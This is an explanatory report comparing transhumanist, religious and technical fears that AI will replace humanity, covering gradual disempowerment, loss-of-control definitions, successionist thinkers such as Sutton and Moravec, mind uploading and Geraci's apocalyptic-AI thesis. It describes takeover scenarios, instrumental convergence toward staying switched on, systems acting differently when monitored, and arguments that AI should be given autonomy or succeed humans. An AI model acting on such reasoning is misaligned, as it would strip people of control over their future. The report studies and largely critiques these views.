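# Public fears that advanced AI will succeed humanity: transhumanist, religious-apocalyptic and technical versions compared

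## Three versions of the fear that machines will take humanity's place

Many people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day take humanity's place. In this report, succession means that AI systems replace humans in deciding the future, whether humans die out, merge with machines or live on without power. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of the field, raised the possibility that humans would lose control of machines.

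In the transhumanist version of the fear, machines or "uploaded" minds (human minds copied from the brain into a computer) are the next stage of evolution. In the religious-apocalyptic version, advanced AI appears at the end of the present world as a false god, a sign of the end or the way to a new world. The technical version is an engineering argument that capable systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend could escape human control, whether or not they are conscious.

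### One future, told three times

Suppose that late in this century AI systems do almost all paid work. Companies that kept human managers failed because their rivals' software made decisions faster and ran all night. Governments live on taxes from AI firms. Elections still take place, but ministers sign what the systems draft because no official can follow the reasoning. Most people have no job and live comfortably on an income from the state. A growing share of the world's energy goes to computing projects whose purpose nobody can explain to them. One year a government tries to return its ports and power grid to human control. Its engineers report that nobody knows how to run them and that a shutdown would starve the cities within weeks, so the government drops the plan.

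*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that machines could take humanity's place without a war and without any AI system plotting for power. According to the paper, economies and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and both depend on human labour and thought. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages, for example, has to keep those citizens alive, educated and more or less content. Once machines do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. People's deliberate influence then weakens too, because without economic weight they have little to bargain with.

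*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares the result to countries that live on oil rents and so need little from their citizens. The comparison is rough, since oil states differ widely in how they treat their people, but it gives a real example of the incentive. The failed attempt to retake the ports is based on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which describes infrastructure so dependent on AI that people cannot undo that dependence without risking collapse. The paper calls these people "passengers in an autonomous economy".

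A transhumanist, who wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including death, could tell the same events as a success. In this telling, the systems in charge are humanity's descendants, and some of them used to be human: people who copied their minds into machines and now think faster and never age. Those who stayed biological enjoy a long retirement. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made such hopes famous in popular books. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) treats these books as one genre within a wider movement. Transhumanism doesn't require these hopes, since a person can want a longer and healthier life without wanting machines to succeed humanity.

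A religious believer might tell the story as prophecy. Apocalypticism is the belief that the present corrupt world will soon end and a transformed one will replace it. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) writes that early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers felt alienated within the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected purified bodies in which to live there. The believer telling the story would see the comfortable crowd as giving an idol the obedience it owed to God, while the faithful refuse the state's income and suffer for it. Geraci told AI and Faith, an organisation concerned with religion and AI, that in this outlook evil seems to be winning until God creates a perfect new world. Another believer might think the machines will bring that world about. Geraci argues that popular science writing on AI follows the same pattern without God.

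A safety researcher, whose job is to keep AI systems doing what people intend, would tell the story without destiny or God. In her version, developers trained the systems to pursue targets such as profit and growth, which were imperfect proxies for what people wanted, and the systems pursued them well. Each decision to delegate more to the systems made sense to whoever made it. By the time the harm was plain, nobody could correct the systems without unbearable losses. Many of her colleagues expect a faster takeover, in which a system hides its aims and seizes power. They rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.

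### Consciousness, superintelligence and loss of control

Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) distinguishes this lived experience from intelligence, such as a machine's ability to solve problems or converse coherently. A model may also correctly name the company that made it or recognise that it is being tested, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that neither ability shows whether the model feels anything.

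A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. By these definitions, a machine could be superintelligent without having any experiences, or conscious but only as intelligent as a mouse.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kulveit and colleagues would count the future described above as an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it stayed well fed, because people would have permanently lost the power to direct resources to ends they choose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition instead covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which arguably includes machines built by humans, so a transhumanist could accept it and still deny that succession was a catastrophe.

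Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost. Experts have not agreed on one definition. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, compares those in use. Some authors tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for control to be recovered. The Singapore Consensus, an expert statement on research priorities, describes a state with "no clear path to regaining control".

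Stix and colleagues propose a scale instead, with one axis for severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and another for persistence (how hard it is to stop). They mark off three degrees:

- a deviation, which causes some harm and which people can contain fairly easily;
- a bounded loss of control, which does great damage and which people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost;
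- a strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, human extinction being the standard case.

The study leaves out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. So two competent researchers could agree on every fact in the story of the ports and the power grid and still disagree about whether to call it loss of control. The story qualifies under the broader definition, because the government could have taken the grid back only by starving its cities.

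### Where the versions differ

| Question | Transhumanist version | Religious-apocalyptic version | Technical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the outcome? | Evolution, carried on through technology | A divine plan, often with human pride or idolatry as the occasion | Systems with goals their makers did not intend, which people can no longer correct |
| Must the machine be conscious? | For the hope, usually yes, since an heir without experiences is a poor heir; for the fear, no | No; an idol can be an empty object | No |
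| Is the outcome inevitable? | Yes, according to its best-known authors | Yes in its broad course; the part AI plays is a matter of interpretation | No; it depends on what people build and how they use it |
| Is it good or bad? | Good to most of its authors, bad to many of their readers | Terrible for a time, then good for the faithful | Bad |
| What could prevent it? | Little, apart from delay | Nothing human; a person can only choose a side | Better ways to set and check a system's goals, strict limits on what it may do, or a decision not to build it |

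Whether the outcome is inevitable has the largest practical consequences of the five questions. Geraci reports that the authors he studied consider the machine future both inevitable and morally good, and that ancient apocalyptic writers believed theirs was preordained. People have reason to pass laws to change the outcome only if they think it depends on human choices. Otherwise, they can only welcome it, dread it or prepare for it.

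The transhumanist and religious-apocalyptic versions each have a hopeful form and a fearful form. Apocalyptic believers are waiting for a better world, and they believe the destruction of this one will open the way to it. In a book extract published by ThePrint, Geraci complains that Hollywood uses the word "apocalyptic" for films that stop at the destruction. These films show the terror without the redemption that made it bearable for believers.

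The transhumanist hope similarly gave rise to a fear. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Joy (2000) wrote that his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference. *Joy to the World*, a commentary on the essay, traces Joy's nightmares to Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It also credits Moravec with one of Joy's scenarios, in which robots outcompete humans for land and energy much as placental mammals displaced marsupials in the Americas. Kurzweil and Moravec took comfort from what they wrote, but Joy read them and concluded that humans might become an endangered species. He did not dispute their forecast, only whether the outcome would be good.

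The technical version has no such hopeful form. Its proponents may be optimistic about avoiding the outcome, but nobody who accepts the argument looks forward to losing control.

### Three claims that people run together

Public debate often treats three claims as one: that machines will be conscious, that they will displace humans, and that this would be right. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes increasingly blurred lines between artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans in every area), superintelligence and artificial consciousness, all of which raise fears for human survival. But whether a machine can have experiences is a problem in the study of mind, while displacement is a forecast about power and its rightness is a moral judgement, so a good argument for one claim does not support the others.

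A person can believe that machines will feel without expecting them to rule. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) takes possible sentience in AI seriously as a moral risk that people ought to handle responsibly. Its concern is what might happen to the machines, and its argument does not depend on machines taking over.

Others expect, or at least fear, displacement but have no interest in whether machines have feelings. In the New York Times, Russell (2019) worried about a machine that looks further ahead than people can and pursues the objective they gave it, rather than the film plot of a robot "that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans". *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise separates deception from consciousness, arguing that a completely unconscious system could be dangerous if it can tell when people are monitoring it and behave differently when they are not.

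The moral claim is called successionism, the view that replacing humanity with worthy AI would be good, or at least acceptable. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 article by the journalist Sigal Samuel, reports on an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to take over. Most people who talk this way also expect such machines to arrive, but the moral claim doesn't depend on that. A philosopher could hold that a wiser and kinder being would deserve to inherit the world, while believing that engineers will never build one and that no computer will ever feel anything.

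People who expect powerful AI can agree that some form of succession could be good and still disagree about whether the likely one would be. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay hostile to successionism, accuses its defenders of switching between two claims. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen and even be desirable. The bold claim is that whatever succession is likely to happen, if nobody prevents it, will be good. A reader can accept the modest claim and reject the bold one. The essay itself comes close to this position, allowing that a much wiser humanity might some day choose a handover.

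Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes two eminent AI researchers whose views show how much depends on the moral claim alone. Richard Sutton said that biological extinction was "not the point", since human intelligence could continue without biological humans. Yoshua Bengio called this kind of thinking "playing dice with humanity's future" and wanted to make efforts in that direction a crime.

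The claims are logically separate, but people do use one to support another. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that many philosophers regard consciousness as sufficient for moral status, though it leaves machine consciousness an open question. The philosophers' view can easily lead to the thought that enough conscious machines might outweigh humanity. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), which favours building AI that is provably not conscious, argues that an AI that believes itself conscious, or a company that believes this of its AI, could conclude that morality favours the machines in every conflict, up to killing all humans. The belief would be dangerous whether or not it was true. The paper concedes that problems of control would remain with machines that feel nothing, so building them would not remove the technical version of the fear.

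### What each kind of evidence can establish

A text can establish what its author believed at a certain date, and sometimes where the author got the belief, but not that it is true or that many people share it. Geraci thinks the religious ideas in the popular robotics books he studies shape public debate and funding whether or not the books' predictions are accurate.

The origin of a belief also does not settle whether it is true. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the spread of successionism partly to the comfort it gives people who are building something they have reason to fear. One reader fairly replied in the comments that anyone could tell a similar story about belief in the dangers of AI. Likewise, a forecast's resemblance to an old prophecy is not evidence against the forecast, though it may help explain why people find it easy to believe.

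A formal argument shows what follows if its premises hold. Observations of real AI systems can supply or undermine some of those premises, but a laboratory test shows only what a particular model did under particular conditions. How a later model would behave in ordinary use still has to be inferred.

Poll results depend heavily on wording because polls count the people who agree with a particular statement. A prompted question names AI as a danger and asks for a view, while an unprompted one lets respondents name dangers themselves. The same person may agree, when asked, that AI could end humanity but never bring it up otherwise. Prompted questions therefore miss what pollsters call salience, or how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about. No public poll, however large, is evidence about whether machines will displace anyone.

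Researchers need an experiment to learn what causes a belief. They randomly assign people to read different texts, then compare their answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, what people read changed what they said. Researchers need another experiment to find out whether the change lasts a month or survives a conversation with someone who disagrees.

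## Writings that welcome machine heirs

Most of those who made machine succession famous favoured it, and several built intelligent machines professionally. They disagree about who the heirs will be. Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton expect new beings to take over, though both leave room for altered humans. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and Ray Kurzweil expect people to rebuild themselves as machines. Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, expects a world war over machine succession.

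### Five authors and their heirs

In the nineteenth century, Samuel Butler imagined machines evolving past people, but Hans Moravec attached dates to the idea. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicts a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have pushed it aside. He argues that genes once carried nearly all the information human life depended on, but people now also rely on knowledge stored in brains, libraries and computers. This knowledge changes far faster than genes do, and machines already help maintain it. When machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves without help, he expects that culture will no longer need human bodies and human DNA will be "out of a job".

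In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) estimated when computers would match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second. A computer needed at least 100 instructions to work out each signal, or a billion instructions per second in total. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got ten trillion instructions per second. Computing power had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain soon after 2009 and a personal computer to match it by about 2029.

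In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected "universal" robots with the brainpower of reptiles between 2000 and 2010, first in factories and later in some homes, and robots that reason like humans between 2030 and 2040. Graphics cards for home computers passed ten trillion operations per second in the 2010s, ahead of his schedule, but nobody could buy a household robot with reptile-level brainpower in 2010. He had measured the hardware and expected roboticists to develop the software by retracing the evolution of animals.

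Moravec welcomed the outcome partly because he thought death was wasteful. A person's genes survive in their children, but most of what the person has learned is lost. He also wanted to take part. He wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk.

Moravec told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that governments could provide for the people left behind by taxing robot-run companies and lowering the retirement age step by step until it reached birth. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for Wired magazine, Platt found him unworried because he thought the robots would love us. But extracts from the profile in an archive of predictions at Elon University include a more troubling scenario. A bankrupt company leaves its robot research division unsupervised in space,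 where it turns into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", and Earth's pampered pensioners eventually face machines that plunder every local material. The same extracts describe crafting the machines, and the corporate laws that control them, as the most important thing humanity will ever do. Moravec therefore thought the heirs were certain to arrive, but he left many of the terms to human lawmakers.

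*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) answers its title question, "Yes, but they will be our children." Minsky expected doctors to replace worn-out organs and engineers to add new parts to the brain, until no original part remained. Many of the heirs would be people who had rebuilt themselves, so he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". He wanted longer lives and greater wisdom. He suspected that human intelligence had reached a plateau, whereas a mind on faster hardware could do a year's thinking in half a minute. When he tried the idea of longer lives on several audiences, he was amazed that at least three quarters seemed to find human lives too long already. His scientist friends had few such doubts. These informal polls suggest that the hope appealed less to people outside science.

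Kurzweil brought the merger to a mass audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. In the later book he expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and he dates the "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, to 2045. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would link brains to computers, and the non-biological part of each mind would eventually far exceed the biological part. Kurzweil thinks the result would still be human, not a replacement for humanity, because humans have always gone beyond their limits.

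De Garis is much gloomier. The heirs in *The Artilect War* (2005) are "artilects", or artificial intellects, which would surpass humans almost without limit. He expects people to split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would go to war to prevent it, and he expects the war to kill billions. The Terrans would fight because they understand the Cosmists perfectly well. De Garis considers an artilect more dangerous than an atomic bomb, which has no mind and stays under human control. He still sides with the Cosmists because he thinks a godlike intelligence matters more than one biological species, though he admits that the choice troubles him.

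Sutton, a prominent defender of succession, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for the handover to AI rather than resist it. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a University of Toronto conference the same year that granting autonomy to advanced AI might be desirable and even necessary.

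Sutton put the case most compactly in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they will go beyond the human level to superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to people augmented by it, is inevitable, though it could turn out well or badly.

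Sutton asks people to think well of AI succession because he sees it as a great stage in the history of the universe. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds could understand and redesign one another. He thinks people can choose whether to regard such minds as offspring or as strangers, and he would choose to be proud of them. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. In an abstract for a later talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

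### The argument they share

None of the five sets out the argument in quite this form, but most of them rely on some version of it:

1. A mind is a pattern of activity, and the pattern can run on any suitable material.
2. Evolution favours the more capable, so more capable machines will displace humans.
3. Value lies in intelligence or experience, wherever it occurs, and not in a species.
4. So the replacement of humans by better machines is progress.

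Minsky gives the best defence of the idea that a mind is a pattern. He points out that each system in the brain has evolved to ignore most details of the smaller parts it depends on. An engineer who reproduced the important effects of each part on the others should therefore get a working brain. This is a good reason to expect the right behaviour, but a weaker reason to expect experiences. Minsky accuses people who doubt this of believing in a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He adds that if a machine could switch methods whenever it got stuck, you would certainly think it was conscious. Even if you did, you might be wrong. And even if a mind could run on silicon, the systems that companies build might not have one.

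The appeal to evolution is weaker, because selection rewards whatever leaves the most descendants. Minsky's own essay contains an awkward example, a Mediterranean octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death. If a researcher removes a certain gland, the octopus eats again and lives twice as long, yet evolution kept the gland. Machines might win a contest for resources merely by copying themselves quickly. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, expect "a better and more competitive organism" to crowd humans out, but their evolutionary argument supports only the claim that it would be more competitive.

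Sutton's claim that the most intelligent gain power has a similar problem. It fits the relation between humans and other animals. Among humans, though, the cleverest seldom rule, because laws, wealth and numbers also matter, and people disagree about whether any of these would restrain a superintelligence. The lack of a world government doesn't make the outcome certain either. States agreed without one to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They had much less to lose than they would by giving up AI, so the precedent is modest, but it casts doubt on the word "inevitable". Sutton himself was more cautious in his undated slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, where he put the chance that human-level AI would ever arrive at about 90 per cent.

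Many people already partly accept that worth doesn't depend on species, since they object to cruelty to animals. The phrase "intelligence or experience" is harder to accept, because one can exist without the other. If worth depends on experience, a superintelligence that felt nothing would leave the universe worthless, whatever it achieved. Moravec believed that the beginnings of awareness he saw in robots would grow into consciousness like ours. Sutton doesn't mention consciousness in his argument to Patel. Anyone who values experience and wants to hand the world to machines would first have to know whether those machines have experiences, and nobody knows how to find out.

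Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that machines should replace people. If a machine's happiness counts as much as a person's, the person's still counts, so the premises are equally consistent with adding machine minds and keeping the people. The case for replacement needs a further premise, that greater happiness in one being makes up for the death of another. Few people believe this about humans. If they did, they would let doctors kill unhappy people to make room for happier ones.

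### Mind uploading and the copy

Uploading would let living people join the machine heirs, and much of the transhumanist hope depends on it. The best-known description is a scene in Moravec's *Mind Children*, in which a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain and writes a program that behaves as the layer does. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the program. When he notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the layer below. Eventually the skull is empty and the program is running in a computer, and in Moravec's telling the patient wakes up in a new body. Moravec holds that a person is a pattern and a process, and he calls the rest "mere jelly".

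Minsky argued that building a brain need not take long. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could build the hundred trillion connections he ascribed to the brain in a little over a day. The quantity of information seemed manageable too. Experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer suggested that people retain at most about two bits a second. Over a century of twelve-hour days, that comes to some three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. But that total covers only what people can reproduce in a test. No one knows how much more of the brain makes someone the person they are, and the construction machines don't exist.

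The philosophical difficulty would remain even if they did. Suppose a scanner reads a woman's brain without damaging it, and a computer wakes up convinced that it is her. She is still lying on the table and can't see what the computer sees. If a technician offered to kill her because the computer had preserved her, she would have good reason to refuse. The computer would have been the same if she had died during the scan. If it is only a copy when she lives, it is hard to see how her death could turn it into her.

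Kurzweil prefers replacing the brain gradually to scanning and copying it. Gradual replacement seems to let the patient survive, because nobody dies from losing one cell and the original and the copy never exist at the same time. But in *The Singularity Is Near* he notes that both methods produce the same machine, so slowness alone can hardly explain why the patient would survive one and not the other.

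The philosopher Derek Parfit offers uploaders a better reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues that people should care about whether their memories, intentions and character continue, and that this can matter as much as ordinary survival even when the result isn't strictly the same person. On that view, the woman on the table has less to fear than she thinks. Many philosophers disagree, and asking the upload wouldn't settle the question, since it would report that it had survived whichever side was right.

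If the copy objection is right, people who upload themselves die and leave an heir with their memories. The merger that Minsky and Kurzweil promise would then replace humans gradually, as individuals volunteered. The objection wouldn't affect Sutton's argument, because it doesn't require anyone to be uploaded. But he warned Patel that a digital mind that sent out copies to learn things and then reabsorbed them might take in viruses or hidden goals and lose itself.

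### Successionism in Silicon Valley and New York

The word "successionism" is recent, but technology leaders were already arguing about the idea in 2015. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" at a gathering that year, because Musk disagreed with his view that digital minds should take over. The story became public through Musk and other guests, not through Page, so Page's reasoning is known only in outline.

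Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, followed in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants people to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning living bodies. Vox lists some powerful sympathisers. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon in a post, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Such support is weak evidence of successionism, because a person can want AI quickly, for money or for medicine, and still expect humans to stay in charge of it.

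Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, talks openly about succession. His podcast asks researchers how to define and create a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1993. Sutton was his guest on the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. He described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that happens to carry it, and asked whether a better carrier should take over. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy.

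Over drinks, a biologist told Vox's Sigal Samuel that humans should merge with AI, though only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in it. A Wall Street Journal essay called people with this outlook "cheerful apocalyptics".

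Nobody knows how many AI developers agree with him. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, and people who accept an invitation to discuss humanity's successor are a poor sample of their industry. Some of them came to disagree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, but not whether they would object. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking developers that question. A few founders and investors could have a great deal of influence without many followers, but their influence can't be judged from a guest list.

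### Opponents and replies

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, thinks far more people share this attitude than call themselves successionists. Torres distinguishes human extinction from human extinction that leaves no successors. Many people who campaign against existential risk object only to the second, Torres argues, because they hope for posthuman or digital descendants. On this account, they disagree with open successionists about which machines should replace us and when. The charge fits writers who care about the future of intelligent life in general, but it is less fair to people who want humans to live on alongside whatever comes next. People can also hope for strange descendants in the distant future without accepting anyone's death now.

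Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, thinks successionism spreads because it comforts people who build AI. In his account, they want to think of themselves as good and have grown up with technology that mostly improved people's lives, but AI is dangerous and the prospect of becoming obsolete makes them sad. Believing that machines are humanity's noble heirs relieves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes and human obsolescence as progress. Kulveit suspects that chatbots help spread milder versions of the idea when they claim to be conscious or talk of partnership with humans.

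If he is right, successionism should be most common among the people closest to AI development, and it should grow as the technology advances. Nobody has the figures to check this. Even if the figures matched his prediction, the reason might be that people who already liked the idea of machine heirs chose to build them. The theory also fits Moravec poorly, because he was enthusiastic about machine heirs in the late 1980s. By his own estimate, laboratory computers were then about as powerful as an insect's nervous system, so their builders had little to feel guilty about.

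Other opponents defend loyalty to one's own species. Samuel writes in Vox that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". On this view, people may protect humanity without first showing that the universe is better off with it, just as a mother may feed her son without proving that he is the best child in the school. Most people also expect their children to inherit the world, and a few engineers have no authority to give it away on their behalf.

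Page and those who agree with him consider loyalty to one's own species a prejudice, much like a racist's loyalty to his own race. The comparison works against anyone who would torture a machine that could feel, because loyalty to a family or a species doesn't excuse cruelty to outsiders. It is much weaker against people who only refuse to let humanity die out for the machine's benefit.

Sutton objects to what he calls entitlement, the feeling that those who were here first should always have things their way. His slides add a practical warning that people who make superintelligent slaves will have made superintelligent adversaries. He defines a slave as one who works for someone else unwillingly and would stop if nobody used force. He would rather share power with AI and extend human empathy to it. But by his definition, a system that wanted to do its work would not be a slave. And if engineers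 don't know how to build such a system, the warning is as much a reason not to build superintelligence as to set it free.

Patel accepted every step of Sutton's argument for inevitability and still wasn't reassured. He said that calling the machines our offspring is little comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. A Russian in the 1900s might have been tired of the tsar but still wanted to know what kind of change was coming. Patel suggested treating AI as parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on, then endorsed a condition of his own, that change should be voluntary. Vox guesses that the average person would find succession repugnant, and Sutton didn't explain how a voluntary succession could go ahead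 if most people refused.

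## Apocalyptic religion and AI

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil wrote as scientists and did not rely on God, yet in their books they promise eternal life, the return of the dead and a transformed universe. Geraci calls such writing Apocalyptic AI and argues that it follows a pattern that Jewish and Christian authors set about two thousand years ago. Religion may therefore have helped shape the hope that machines will succeed humanity. Some of the fiercest opponents of that hope are also religious, and many people who believe in God see the technology as an idol or a sign that the Antichrist is near.

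### The four elements of Geraci's thesis

An apocalypse, in the strict sense, is a text in which God or an angel reveals a hidden plan to a human being. Geraci's examples include 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra, which Jewish authors wrote after Roman soldiers destroyed the Jerusalem temple in 70 CE, and Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. He also includes Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, which is not an apocalypse in this sense but shares the outlook. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) divides the thesis into four elements: a universe split in two, people who feel alienated in it, a glorious new world, and human beings remade to live there.

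The split is plainest in 4 Ezra, which survives as part of 2 Esdras. In the translation on Bible Study Tools' *2 Esdras 7:50*, an angel tells Ezra that God "has made not one world but two". The wicked flourish in this world, and only a few righteous people will enjoy the next. Moravec and Kurzweil separate mind from body, software from hardware and machines from biology. They place nearly all value in the mind and treat the body as a hindrance to it.

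Ezra complains in the same passage that an evil heart has "alienated us from God". In *2 Baruch*, God predicts that people will suffer so much that they will think he no longer remembers the earth. Moravec and Kurzweil complain instead about biology, and in Geraci's account they despair because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Their unhappiness may be similar to Ezra's, but he blames sin, while they blame biological limits that are nobody's fault.

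In both 2 Baruch and Revelation, the new world arrives in stages. In 2 Baruch, twelve woes, including famine, earthquakes and falling fire, come before the Messiah. The earth then becomes so fertile that a single vine bears a billion grapes, each yielding a cor of wine (several hundred litres). Afterwards the Messiah returns in glory and the dead rise. In Revelation, Jesus reigns for a thousand years before the new heaven and new earth appear. Geraci and Robinson see the same sequence in the AI books, where technology creates a paradise on earth before biological life gives way to machines.

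Religious apocalypses and predictions about AI can even describe similar settings. The day of judgment in 4 Ezra, as translated in Posen Library's *The Messianic Kingdom*, has no sun, moon, clouds, summer or winter, only the splendour of God. Moravec expected robots spreading through space to leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought".

Apocalyptic religion and AI futurism are most alike in expecting human beings to be remade. In Posen Library's *The Transformation of the Wicked and the Righteous*, a chapter of 2 Baruch, Baruch asks God what shape people will have on the last day and whether they will take back their present form. God answers that the righteous will change "into the splendour of angels", in the wording of Intertextual Bible's *Jubilees 23:30*, and will take any form they desire. Paul tells the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the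 kingdom of God. Kurzweil thinks that in a virtual world "a virtual body will do just fine". *The Coming Kingdom*, Bishop's (2021) summary of Geraci's argument, describes believers in both as longing for a kingdom without corruption, mortality or pain.

Moravec and Kurzweil also hope to bring back the dead by simulating them in such detail that the replica is as good as the original. In 2 Baruch, God first raises the dead in their old form, so that the living can recognise them, and then transforms them. Readers who trust God can trust him to raise the right person, but Moravec can rely only on his theory that a person is a pattern, which leaves him with the problem of whether a copy is the same person as the original.

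Geraci also concedes in a later book extract, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, that most apocalyptic believers objected to the sinful bodies people have now, not to bodies in general. Paul expected a better body, whereas a program running in a computer has no body unless somebody builds it one. According to Geraci and Robinson, Noreen Herzfeld had already argued in 2002 that advocates of posthuman life were at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

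### Singler's study of hope and despair

Geraci relied mainly on books, although he also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life. The anthropologist Beth Singler looked for apocalyptic thinking in people's conversations about AI. She contrasts "existential hope", the expectation that technology will perfect human life, with "existential despair", the expectation that machines will dominate or destroy it. She argues that anxiety underlies both.

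Singler's example of hope was a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran it, and the audience reached 50 to 60 people, with about four men for every woman. One speaker, whom she calls E, wanted to redesign human biology to make people happier from birth. Others discussed leaving Earth in forms that might no longer look human. During a discussion group, Singler suggested that the society's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, which the members strongly denied.

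Singler studied despair by reading LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking, without posting there herself. She focused on a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010, in which a future superintelligence aims to end suffering as soon as possible. It might punish everyone who had heard that it could exist but had not helped to build it, and it might simulate the dead to punish them too. The threat of eternal torment would push people to build the machine today. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of the idea and wrote that it had psychologically damaged some readers. Singler also collected Twitter reactions to a 2018 video of a robot leaping over obstacles. Many were jokes about the *Terminator* films.

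About 84 per cent of the LessWrong users who answered a question on religion in 2016 held no religious views, so Singler had found ideas of hell and judgment in a mostly secular group. Some users themselves compared Roko's idea to what they had heard in Sunday school, or to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is so great. These unprompted comparisons are better evidence of a similarity to religion than an observer's would be.

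One conference and one notorious forum thread can't show how common such feelings are. Singler's claim about anxiety is also hard to disprove, because she treats E's wish to end suffering as a sign of anxiety about the present. By that standard, almost anyone who wants to improve the world is anxious.

### Resemblance, descent and longing

Geraci makes three claims that need different evidence: that the AI story resembles the ancient apocalyptic one, that it descends from it, and that religious longing explains why people believe the AI story.

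To establish a resemblance, a scholar has to compare the texts and then check that the same pattern doesn't appear everywhere. Geraci compares them carefully and reports exceptions, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. The second step is harder, because Marxists also described a corrupt present, alienated workers and a coming society with a new kind of human being. Some historians trace Marxism to Christian prophecy too, which would mean the pattern spread widely. Others could answer that unhappy people everywhere imagine a disaster followed by a better world.

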